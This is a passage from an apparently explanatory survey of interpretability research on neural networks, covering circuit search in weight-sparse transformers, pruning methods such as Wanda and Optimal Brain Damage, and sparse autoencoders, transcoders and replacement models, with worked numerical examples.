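Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the correct word. Other nodes add unrelated information, bringing the vector's length to 100. A circuit keeps five of the 100 nodes and almost nothing else, and its vector has length 1. Apart from a constant factor, and ignoring LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean, the signal after normalization is as follows:

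| | Signal before | Divisor | Signal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Circuit with its own divisor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Circuit with the full network's divisor | 0.5 | 100 | 0.005 |

The circuit keeps five nodes, 5% of the total, but produces a signal five times as strong as the full network's. If it used the full network's divisor, the signal would be one twentieth as strong, which is what the five nodes contribute.

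Drori therefore recorded the divisors from the full network on each batch of text and used them in the circuit. Circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss, so the rescaling had made them look too small. With fixed divisors, circuits from one sparse network did better on same-gender prompts, while those from a smaller network did worse. Drori tuned the search only once for each network and task, so chance in the choice of settings may explain part of the difference. Fixing the divisors corrects a known distortion but doesn't ensure that the search finds the rule the network uses.

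### Random and adversarial ablation

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple components, replied to Drori's post that the problem comes from removing everything outside the circuit at once. If two discarded nodes add 5 and −5 to the score of the correct word, removing both changes nothing, and the circuit appears to do the task alone. In a large network, the search can find many sets of important nodes whose effects cancel out. Removing only the node that adds 5 would expose the mistake.

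The proposed remedy is to remove some of the discarded nodes and leave the others running, choosing them at random or, better, with an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination. If the discarded nodes don't matter, removing any combination of them should do little harm. According to the reply, this also removes the need to fix the LayerNorm divisors. The adversary has to choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of text, because it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise on individual inputs.

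Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues use an adversary of this kind in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). Their method looks for components of the weights, only a few of which matter on any given input, and trains them to preserve the network's output even when an adversary chooses which of the others to remove. They explain that the previous version removed components at random and had no such protection. They applied the new method to a language model with about 67 million parameters. In the post announcing the work, they write that the adversary seemed important for identifying which components affect the output, and that this casts doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks. This evidence comes from one small model and from the method's own developers, but the test could also be applied to other researchers' circuits.

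These replies and Drori's experiments don't count against sparse training itself. Drori concludes that the circuit search is flawed and that the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. A better search might confirm that sparse networks have smaller circuits, but Drori notes that someone would have to check.

### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They remove one weight at a time, leave the rest of the network intact, and test whether a short description can predict where in ordinary text the weight matters. The test isn't tied to a task, so an explanation that holds only on a few chosen prompts will fail.

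For each weight, a program finds the places in the text where removing it most changes the network's predictions. A language model reads these places, with up to eight tokens on either side, and writes short Python functions that should return "true" wherever the weight matters. One such function checks whether the current word is `import` or `from`. The program tries about 100 candidates and keeps the best, using two measures:

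recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight active only where the function is true − normal loss) / Δ

inverse = 1 − (loss with the weight active only where the function is false − normal loss) / Δ

Here Δ is the increase in loss from removing the weight everywhere. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a weight passes if its score is at least 0.75. If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, restoring it only where the function is true might leave an increase of 0.0001, which gives a recovery of 0.9. If restoring it only where the function is false leaves an increase of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8, so the weight passes. The function may be true on at most half of the text, which rules out descriptions such as "always".

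The table gives the percentage of nonzero MLP weights that passed. In the last column, a weight counts only if its average score over ten further samples of text is reliably high.

| Network | Text used to write the description | New text | Reliable over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
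| Pythia-70m, a small dense language model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse networks, higher than these reliable rates. Either way, sparse training made single weights much easier to describe. Drori's two networks offer the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The reliable rate is about six times as high in the sparse one. This is partly because a dense network spreads its computation over many weights, so removing one has an effect too small to explain. But sparse networks also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size.

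The great majority of weights in a sparse network are trivially interpretable because they are zero, but this is not very informative, since zeros do nothing. Of the nonzero weights, at least 85% have no reliable description yet. The share also depends on the language model that writes the descriptions. It varied by up to 30 percentage points across four models, though the order of the networks stayed the same.

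Some of the unexplained weights may need richer descriptions. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the network less likely to close a string too early. A function based only on the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the function could also use up to eight earlier tokens, the score rose to 0.83. The functions still can't express facts such as whether a phrase refers to a person, and they describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also drew all their test samples from the same kind of text, so they don't know whether the descriptions hold on other kinds.

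## Pruning a network after training

Pruning can simplify an existing network, which sparse training can't do because it builds a new one. After pruning, engineers usually train the remaining weights for a while to recover lost accuracy. This process takes far less computation than sparse training, and anyone who has both the original and the pruned network can compare them.

### Choosing which weights to remove

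The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed removing the weights whose deletion would raise the training error least. Testing every weight separately would take too long, so they estimated the effect with a Taylor series. If each weight *u*ₖ changes by Δ*u*ₖ, the error changes by about

Δ*E* ≈ Σₖ *g*ₖ Δ*u*ₖ + ½ Σₖ *h*ₖₖ (Δ*u*ₖ)² + ½ Σⱼ≠ₖ *h*ⱼₖ Δ*u*ⱼ Δ*u*ₖ

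Here *g*ₖ is the slope of the error as *u*ₖ changes, *h*ₖₖ is its curvature, and *h*ⱼₖ describes how two weights interact. After training, the error is at a minimum, so the slopes are zero. Le Cun and colleagues also ignored the interactions, since even their small network had millions of them. Deleting a weight means changing it by −*u*ₖ, which leaves the weight's saliency:

*s*ₖ = *h*ₖₖ *u*ₖ² / 2

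A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 50 has a saliency of 0.25, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1 has a saliency of 0.125. Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight, even though it matters twice as much. In a network that read handwritten digits, deleting weights by saliency raised the error much less than deleting them by magnitude. The predicted rise in error was accurate until about 800 of the network's roughly 2,600 weights had been deleted. After that, interactions between weights became too important to ignore. A later method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, takes these interactions into account. The paper that introduced it, *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, warns that magnitude pruning often removes the wrong weights, because small ones can be necessary for a low error.

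Curvatures are expensive to compute for a language model with billions of weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a cheaper method called Wanda. It scores the weight from input *j* to neuron *i* as

*S*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| · ‖*X*ⱼ‖

where ‖*X*ⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over a small sample of text. Wanda then removes the lowest-scoring share of the weights leading into each neuron. The inputs matter because a few activations in large language models are about 100 times larger than the rest, so even a small weight on one of them can have a large effect.

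Removing a weight *w* changes the neuron's output by *wx* on each token, and the squares of these changes add up to the square of the weight's Wanda score. Sun and colleagues point out that Wanda resembles Optimal Brain Damage applied to each neuron's output instead of the whole network's training error.

Suppose an engineer wants to remove half the weights of a neuron with four inputs. The table uses each input's root-mean-square value, which ranks the weights in the same order as Wanda's sum.

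| Weight | Typical size of input | Wanda score | Magnitude pruning | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | keeps | removes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | keeps | removes |
| −0.3 | 2 | 0.60 | removes | keeps |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.00 | removes | keeps |

The two methods remove opposite halves of the weights. If the inputs vary independently around zero, the mean squared change in the neuron's output is 1.36 after magnitude pruning and 0.28 after Wanda. But Wanda also ignores interactions between weights. If the inputs always rise and fall together, the contributions of the last two weights, −0.6 and 1.0, partly cancel. When the inputs have their typical sizes, removing these two weights, as magnitude pruning does, changes the output by 0.4, while removing the two that Wanda selects changes it by 0.68. SparseGPT, another common method, accounts for interactions within a layer and adjusts the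 remaining weights to compensate.

Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B averaged 59.7% accuracy on seven tests before pruning. Removing half its weights without retraining lowered the average to 56.2% with either of the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT, and to 51.1% with magnitude pruning.

### Finetuning and distillation

To recover lost accuracy, engineers can finetune the pruned network, which means training its remaining weights on the true answers. They can also use distillation, which trains the pruned network to reproduce the original's output probabilities. Distillation needs no true answers, but it optimizes fidelity to the original network rather than accuracy.

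Zhang used both on DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, after pruning it with Wanda. Zhang also finetuned an unpruned copy of the original as a control. The table compares each network's outputs with the original's on 5,000 images.

| Network | Same answer as the original | KL divergence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0 | 0.78 |
| Nothing removed, finetuned | 90.0% | 0.75 | 0.89 |
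| 70% removed, finetuned | 87.8% | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 70% removed, distilled | 90.7% | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 90% removed, finetuned | 65.1% | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| 90% removed, distilled | 67.0% | 1.03 | 0.52 |

Finetuning the intact network changed a tenth of its answers, nearly as many as pruning and finetuning together changed at 70% sparsity (the share of weights removed). Much of the divergence from the original network came from higher confidence. Distillation avoided most of this divergence at 70% sparsity, so it is the better choice if people will use the pruned network to study the original. It also didn't reduce accuracy at 90% sparsity, where the distilled network scored 62.6% and the finetuned one 61.5%.

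Removing weights gradually also helps. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) alternate between removing some weights and training a small share of the rest. They choose which weights to remove by multiplying each weight's magnitude by the average size of the error's slope, measured during that training. When they removed 90% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights in one step and then trained it, its perplexity was 34.2, compared with 5.5 for the original. Spreading the same amount of training over four steps reduced this to 22.0, and over 32 steps to 21.0. Without training between steps, perplexity was 463. At 50% sparsity, one step worked as well as many.

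A network that performs very badly right after pruning may still recover with retraining. *Small LLMs* (2026) describes one that had a perplexity of about 24,700 after pruning but matched networks pruned by other methods once it was retrained on 50 billion tokens.

### Accuracy at different levels of sparsity

Vision transformers lose less accuracy than language models when pruned, at least on the usual tests. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over seven tests for the language models. "Gradual" refers to the 32-step method of Randrianantenaina and colleagues.

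| Network and method | Original | 70% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III, Wanda and finetuning | 83.7 | 80.4 | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, Wanda without retraining | 60.2 | 35.3 | 32.3 | 32.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, gradual | 60.2 | 49.2 | 44.5 | 38.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, gradual | 63.4 | 56.3 | 50.2 | 41.9 |

DeiT-III scored 81.6% with half its weights removed, the same as the finetuned but unpruned control, so finetuning, not the missing weights, caused the two-point drop.

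Multiple-choice scores overstate how much a pruned language model can still do, because a network that has lost nearly all its ability still gets some questions right. After magnitude pruning to 90% sparsity, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of about 48,000 but still scored 32.8%. At the same sparsity, the gradual method kept only about a fifth of the original model's lead over that score.

Without retraining, the decline starts earlier. *ROSE* (2026), which refines SparseGPT, reports that LLaMA3-8B's average accuracy was 69.6% with 30% of the weights removed, 65.6% with 50% and 46.1% with 70%. Larger models lose less accuracy. At 50% sparsity, Wanda lowered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B by 3.5 points but that of the 70-billion-parameter version only from 67.1% to 67.0%. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in the Qwen3 models when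 pruning removes whole units instead of single weights.

### Which inputs pruning damages

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large drop on a few kinds of input. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 image classifiers at each level of sparsity and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than average accuracy did, and the images for which the most common answer differed between the pruned and unpruned networks.

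| Weights removed | Accuracy | Affected classes (of 1,000) | Changed images (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger than the gains. The figures for low sparsity are weak evidence, though. At Hooker and colleagues' 5% significance threshold, chance alone would make about 50 classes count as affected. Storing the weights in 16 bits, which hardly altered accuracy, also changed the predictions for 2,019 images, so many of the changes at 30% and 50% sparsity probably have causes other than pruning. The effect at 90% is much too large to explain this way.

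The images that networks classified differently after pruning were already difficult. Unpruned networks were right on 39.8% of them, compared with 76.8% of all images. In a study with 85 people, 44% of these images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. They were also more likely to show several objects (59% against 40%) or to have a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%). Pruning doesn't necessarily make a network worse if it changes the answer on a mislabelled image, but it does if the network starts confusing two kinds of crab.

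Tropeano and colleagues later found similar damage in language networks. Zhang adds that the choice of pruning method has little effect on which classes are harmed. At 90% sparsity, Wanda and magnitude pruning harmed largely the same classes, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But finetuning alone had already changed the accuracy of individual classes about as much as pruning to 70% sparsity then did. Someone who compares a pruned network only with its original could therefore blame pruning for damage that finetuning caused.

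### Interpretable units and modules

Since the early 1990s, some researchers have hoped that pruning would make networks easier to interpret, but *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes progress as limited. Pruning could help if the removed weights only obscure a simpler computation. It could also make a network harder to interpret, because a smaller network may have to represent several concepts in each unit.

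In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested both ideas on ResNet-50, an image classifier. They compared the region of an image where a unit was most active with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as colours, textures and objects. They called the unit interpretable if the overlap with one concept was more than 5% of the two regions' combined area. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until pruning had removed more than 80% of the weights and begun to reduce accuracy. It then fell slowly.

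The concepts that units recognized were less stable than the number of interpretable units. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still recognized the same concept, so only about 55% of the original labels were still correct. Frankle and Bau had reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training and retrained them after each round of pruning, so the units had many chances to change.

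*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) defines a module as a group of neurons whose weights connect them strongly to one another and weakly to the rest of the network. In small image classifiers, pruned networks were often much more modular than random networks with equally sparse weights. If each module did a separate job, researchers could study the modules one at a time.

### Modular weights without simpler circuits

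Zhang tested whether more modular weights lead to simpler decisions. To measure modularity, a program divides each MLP block into 12 groups, chosen to keep strong connections inside a group, and adds up the share of each group's connection strength that leads outside it. It repeats this for copies of the network with randomly rearranged weights. The modularity gap is the copies' average total minus the real network's, so a larger gap means more clearly separated modules.

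Pruning with Wanda raised the gap from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and to 1.03 at 90%, while finetuning alone left it at 0.27. Most of the increase at 70% came from the positions of the removed weights, since the gap was only 0.33 when the shuffled copies kept the same zeros and rearranged only the surviving values.

Pruning did not make the network's decisions simpler. Zhang compared the networks' circuits for 100 classes at matched fidelity. In the original network, a circuit contained 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000. In the four networks pruned with Wanda, circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger, and the 95% interval for each increase excluded zero.

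Circuits in the pruned networks have fewer weights than those in the original, about a third as many at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because the whole network has fewer weights. In the original, circuits contain 22.8% of the weights. After pruning to 70% sparsity and finetuning, they contain a slightly larger share, 24.2% of the remaining 30%, which is 7.3% of the original number. Circuits for different classes also have at least as much in common as before pruning.

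The evidence that pruning does not shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them. Pruned networks lose more accuracy when nodes are replaced with their average values, a method called mean ablation. After this was done to a random 10% of nodes, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, while the finetuned networks at 70% and 90% sparsity kept 50% and 2%. Mean ablation may therefore make the pruned networks' circuits look larger. When Zhang instead replaced removed nodes with values from other images, circuits were still larger at 70% sparsity, but there was no clear difference at 90%. Without the limit on LayerNorm's rescaling, the pruned networks' circuits were slightly smaller, though the intervals for the difference included zero.

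### The finetuned control

Without the finetuned control, the same experiments would have wrongly suggested that pruning makes single neurons less specific. One measure is how well a neuron's activation distinguishes a class from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.853 in the original network, 0.773 in the finetuned control and 0.791 in the network that was 70% sparse. Finetuning caused the whole decline, and pruning reversed part of it. In a second vision transformer, DeiT-B, pruning lowered the measure, so it doesn't reliably make neurons more specific.

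A comparison with the control also shows that pruning caused most of the growth in circuit size. The control's circuits were 0.24 points larger than the original network's, and those of the network pruned to 70% were 0.58 points larger than the control's.

Tests of attribution maps, which rank an image's pixels by their importance to a decision, need a random ranking for comparison. A common test deletes pixels in the map's order and gives better scores to maps that make the network's confidence fall quickly. Pruned networks scored better on this test, but their confidence also fell quickly when Zhang deleted pixels at random. The maps' advantage over a random order shrank from 0.18 in the original network to 0.01 at 90% sparsity.

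### Restoring the removed weights

Comparing circuit sizes is only useful if the circuits contain what the decisions depend on. To check this, Zhang pruned DeiT-III to 70% without retraining and then, for one class at a time, restored some of the removed weights inside the circuit found in the original network, leaving the rest of the network pruned.

Pruning cut accuracy on the class "American alligator" from 92% to 48%, and restoring weights in that class's own circuit brought it back to 92%. Over all 100 classes, restoring weights this way undid 93% of the damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning, measured by the log-probability of the correct class. The restored weights made up about 4% of the weights in the transformer's blocks.

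Restoring any weights might help, so Zhang also restored equal numbers of weights in other classes' circuits and among random nodes. These controls undid at most 42% of the damage. A stricter test matched the restored weights by layer and pruning score, so that higher scores couldn't explain the circuit's larger effect. After pruning with Wanda, restoring weights inside the circuit undid 94% of the damage, while restoring matched weights outside it undid 8%.

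The circuits therefore help explain why pruning harms some classes more than others. Classes with larger circuits in the original network also tended to lose more accuracy at 90% sparsity, with a correlation of about 0.4. But for networks pruned with Wanda, adding circuit size to known factors, such as the original network's uncertainty about the class, did not clearly improve predictions for new classes. The restoration test used only the original network's circuits, so it doesn't validate those of the pruned networks.

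### Pruned networks and networks trained sparse

These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, whose sparse language models had much smaller circuits than dense ones. Zhang suggests that a network that is sparse during training can organize its computation around sparsity, while pruning only removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organized. Wanda and magnitude pruning do not use class information when selecting weights to remove, so there is no reason to expect them to separate the classes.

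Nobody has tested this explanation directly, which would require training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch. Other differences between the two studies could also matter. One used Python code and the other photographs, and Gao and colleagues kept as few as one weight in a thousand, compared with one in ten at Zhang's highest sparsity. The extracted circuits also performed very different tasks, and choosing between two ways to continue a line of code may require fewer nodes than distinguishing an alligator from 999 other classes.

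The two approaches also overlap somewhat. Gao and colleagues' networks start out dense, and Frankle and Bau retrained their pruned networks almost from the beginning. Those retrained networks had plenty of time to reorganize, yet the number of interpretable units did not rise. Late pruning may therefore not fully explain the lack of improvement, although counting interpretable units could miss a change in circuits.

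Zhang also cites evidence that sparse weight decomposition, applied to trained language models, gives smaller circuits at equal fidelity. Pruning keeps the network's original units, while this method creates new ones. Circuits may be large because of the units rather than the number of weights, but existing experiments don't separate the two effects.

### Applying the original's features to a pruned network

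Companies may study a network before pruning it, so it matters whether the analysis still holds afterwards. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) tested this in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. They removed half the weights of Gemma 2 2B, Google's language model, then applied autoencoders trained on the original model to the pruned one.

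The usual quality score measures how well the model works when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. After magnitude pruning, this score fell only from 0.989 to 0.964 in the middle layers. A second score, which measures whether switching off chosen features removes a false association, such as one between gender and profession, fell from 0.305 to 0.130. Wanda did less harm, leaving the first score at 0.989 and lowering the second to 0.240. The features can therefore stop working as intended even when the reconstruction is good on average.

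*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) concludes that existing autoencoders remain usable on models pruned with Wanda up to 50% sparsity. In the smaller Gemma 3 1B, the autoencoder failed to reproduce only 2.4% of the variation in the activations, up from 1.1% before pruning. But the model's perplexity rose from 64 to about 34,000, so the autoencoder was accurately reconstructing the activations of a model that no longer worked.

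The researchers also trained new autoencoders on the pruned models and looked for features that matched those of the original model. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest features had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent ones. The researchers suggest that pruning mainly destroys general features and spares specialized ones.

Another possible explanation is that the high match rates between original and pruned models depend on a shared starting point. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points had far fewer features in common, under 4%. Rare features receive the fewest updates in training, so they may stay close to where they began. Survival was also a poor guide to importance, since switching off the best-matched features changed the model's output no more than switching off the worst-matched ones.

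## Replacing layers with sparse features

Many of the neurons that remain after pruning respond to several unrelated things. An auxiliary network can instead learn a dictionary of sparse features, each meant to have a single meaning. A few of these features can describe a layer's activity only approximately. Using more features makes the description more accurate but also longer.

### Sparse autoencoders

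A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activation vector *x*, converts it into feature activations *f*, and rebuilds the vector from them:

*f* = σ(*E x* + *b*)

*x̂* = *D f* + *c*

*E* and *D* are learned matrices, and *b* and *c* are learned constants. The function σ sets most entries of *f* to zero, for instance by keeping only those above a learned threshold. Each column of *D* is one dictionary entry, so the reconstruction *x̂* is a weighted sum of the dictionary entries whose features are active. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models with between 16,000 and a million features each. The vectors passed between layers in the one-billion-parameter model have only 1,152 numbers.

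Training minimizes

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × number of active features

where *λ* is the price of a feature. Suppose an activation vector equals 3 times one dictionary entry plus 0.4 times another, and the two entries are perpendicular and have length 1. Using both features gives no error and a penalty of 2*λ*. Dropping the weaker one adds an error of 0.4² = 0.16 but saves *λ*, so it lowers the total if *λ* is above 0.16. If *λ* is above 9, the cheapest description of this vector uses no features at all. Raising *λ* therefore removes weak features first, even when they matter to the network's output, because the loss measures only the distance between vectors.

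### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the layer computed them. A transcoder has the same structure but learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can replace the block. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored using transcoders to find circuits, because an autoencoder feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

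With transcoders in place, the direct effect of one feature on a later one equals the first feature's activation times a constant, if the attention patterns and normalization stay fixed. McDougall and colleagues also trained versions with a linear shortcut from input to output, so that the features don't have to represent the linear part of the block's computation. The shortcut reduced the reconstruction error at a given number of active features.

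### Loss recovered

A small reconstruction error can still damage the network's predictions, so researchers also insert the reconstruction into the network and measure its loss on text. Loss recovered compares the result with switching the layer off:

loss recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*ᵣ) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

*L* is the original network's loss, *L*ᵣ is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and *L*₀ is its loss when zeros replace the layer's activations. The usual trade-off curve plots this share against the average number of active features per token. Suppose the original loss is 3.00 and switching off the layer raises it to 8.00. Three autoencoders trained with different values of *λ* might give these results:

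| Active features per token | Loss with reconstruction | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.50 | 90% |
| 50 | 3.20 | 96% |
| 150 | 3.10 | 98% |

Even at a score of 96%, the extra loss of 0.20 raises perplexity from 20.1 to 24.5. The score also depends on how much switching off the layer raises the loss. If the loss rose only to 3.50, the same extra 0.20 would give a score of 60%. McDougall and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the added loss directly. The score, the added loss and perplexity all measure how well the modified network predicts the text, not its fidelity to the original network.

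*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds sparse features to a base model to reproduce R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of that model with further training in reasoning. With an average of 0.1 active features, the adapted model chose a different next token from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 13.6% of the time. With 10, this fell to 9.2%, close to the 8.5% achieved by ordinary finetuning of the MLPs. Most of the benefit came from very few features, but they only had to account for the difference between the two models.

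An autoencoder can use more active features without making each one harder to understand. In Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that autoencoders with more active features or larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, with no significant effect on automated interpretability scores. However, they gave the reader more features to consider.

### Replacing every MLP block

In a full replacement model, sparse features take the place of all the MLP blocks at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built one at Anthropic with cross-layer transcoders. In these, a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP block and every later one. The reconstruction at layer *ℓ* is

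*ŷ*ₗ = Σₖ *D*ₖₗ *f*ₖ, for all layers *k* up to *ℓ*

where *D*ₖₗ holds the contributions of layer *k*'s features to layer *ℓ*. This shortens the explanation when a network strengthens the same signal over several layers, because one feature can represent the whole process. On one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders.

The replacement for a small 18-layer research model, built with 10 million features, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Its features left 11.5% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, with an average of 88 active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, even 30 million features left 21.7% unexplained,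 with an average of 235 active per token. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gave a figure of about 50% for full replacement.

Errors accumulate because each transcoder learned from the original model's activations. In the replacement model, it receives activations that earlier transcoders have already distorted.

Agreement can be much higher on narrow tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from the study's own memory tasks. In *DifFRACT* (2026), transcoders replaced all 32 MLP blocks of an image generator. The pictures kept their composition and style but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

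### Error terms

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model that matches the original exactly. They run the original on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalization divisors, and hold these fixed. At every layer and token, they then add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction:

*ŷ* + (*y* − *ŷ*) = *y*

The error term guarantees an exact match on the prompt, whatever the features are. Even a transcoder with no features would match, because the error term would supply the entire output. An exact match is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything.

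The error terms affect later features but are themselves unexplained. In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, using scrambled spelling and capitals in the prompt. The model refused, but almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

Two scores measure how much the error terms contribute. The completeness score is the share of inputs to the important features and outputs that comes from tokens and other features rather than error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. If an explanation has three steps and error terms supply 20% of the input at each, completeness is 0.80 but the replacement score is 0.8³ = 0.51. On one real prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for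 replacement, while ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.95 and 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows how error terms can hide a change in a model. Researchers edited one fact in a language model, then applied transcoders trained on the unedited version. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 and completeness by about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related facts. The study attributes the smaller drop in completeness to error terms, which accounted for what the old features could no longer represent.

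Readers usually see an even smaller part of the computation, because the full graph of features can have millions of connections. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes circuits built from autoencoder features. The versions that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 would match the full model's performance.

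Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out why the model attends to particular words. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the name came from earlier in the text, but not that the model found it by looking for the word after the previous "Aunt".

Even a graph without error terms could describe the wrong mechanism. To check, Ameisen and colleagues changed feature activations in both the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects had similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Cross-layer features may contribute to these differences. On a prompt about capitals, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version left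 out this interaction. If the original model does strengthen these features over several layers, the cross-layer explanation is shorter and easier to read but misdescribes the steps.

### Interference weights

Features give each unit a clearer meaning, but understanding a network on all inputs also requires knowing how the features connect. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) wrote out all these connections for a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 features and kept an error term so that the output stayed exact. They then calculated a virtual weight for each of the about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

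The network can store so many connections in so few parameters because they all pass through a vector of 256 numbers. Connecting 4,096 features to 4,096 possible next tokens takes 16.8 million virtual weights, but the model computes them from two matrices that together hold 2.1 million numbers. It therefore can't set each connection independently, and some are side effects of others. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight "interference" if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text.

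Turner and colleagues measured a virtual weight's helpfulness as the average rise in loss when they removed it. In a sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had a positive average. If that share holds for the whole set, about 158 million weights are helpful, more than 50 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. Many have tiny effects that could be due to chance, but they estimate that tens of millions would remain after excluding those.

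Measuring helpfulness for every weight required too much computation, so they pruned using an easier-to-compute estimate of how much each weight changes the output probabilities. Removing the lowest 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million virtual weights. When they kept only 1%, roughly the size of the original, the predictions became much worse. By a more optimistic estimate, 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total measured benefit. That would still be 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number, and the estimate doesn't account for how removing many weights together might affect the loss.

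Turner and colleagues suspect that ranking these weights better would not make the model much sparser, and that researchers need different features. Their transcoder was imperfect, and some of its features still had several meanings. The result also comes from one very small network.

### Why a more readable model can be larger

The original transformer is small because its parameters each serve many purposes, which also makes them hard to read. Giving every connection its own number separates those purposes but requires many more numbers. Likewise, an MLP block in Gemma 3 4B has about 79 million weights, while a transcoder with 262,144 features for that block has about 1.3 billion.

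That transcoder can still make a single prediction easier to follow, because only about 47 of its features are active on a typical token. Sparse activity helps less with questions about all possible inputs, since any feature might matter for some of them. Parameter count and active feature count therefore measure different kinds of reading effort, and a method can greatly reduce one while increasing the other.

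### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

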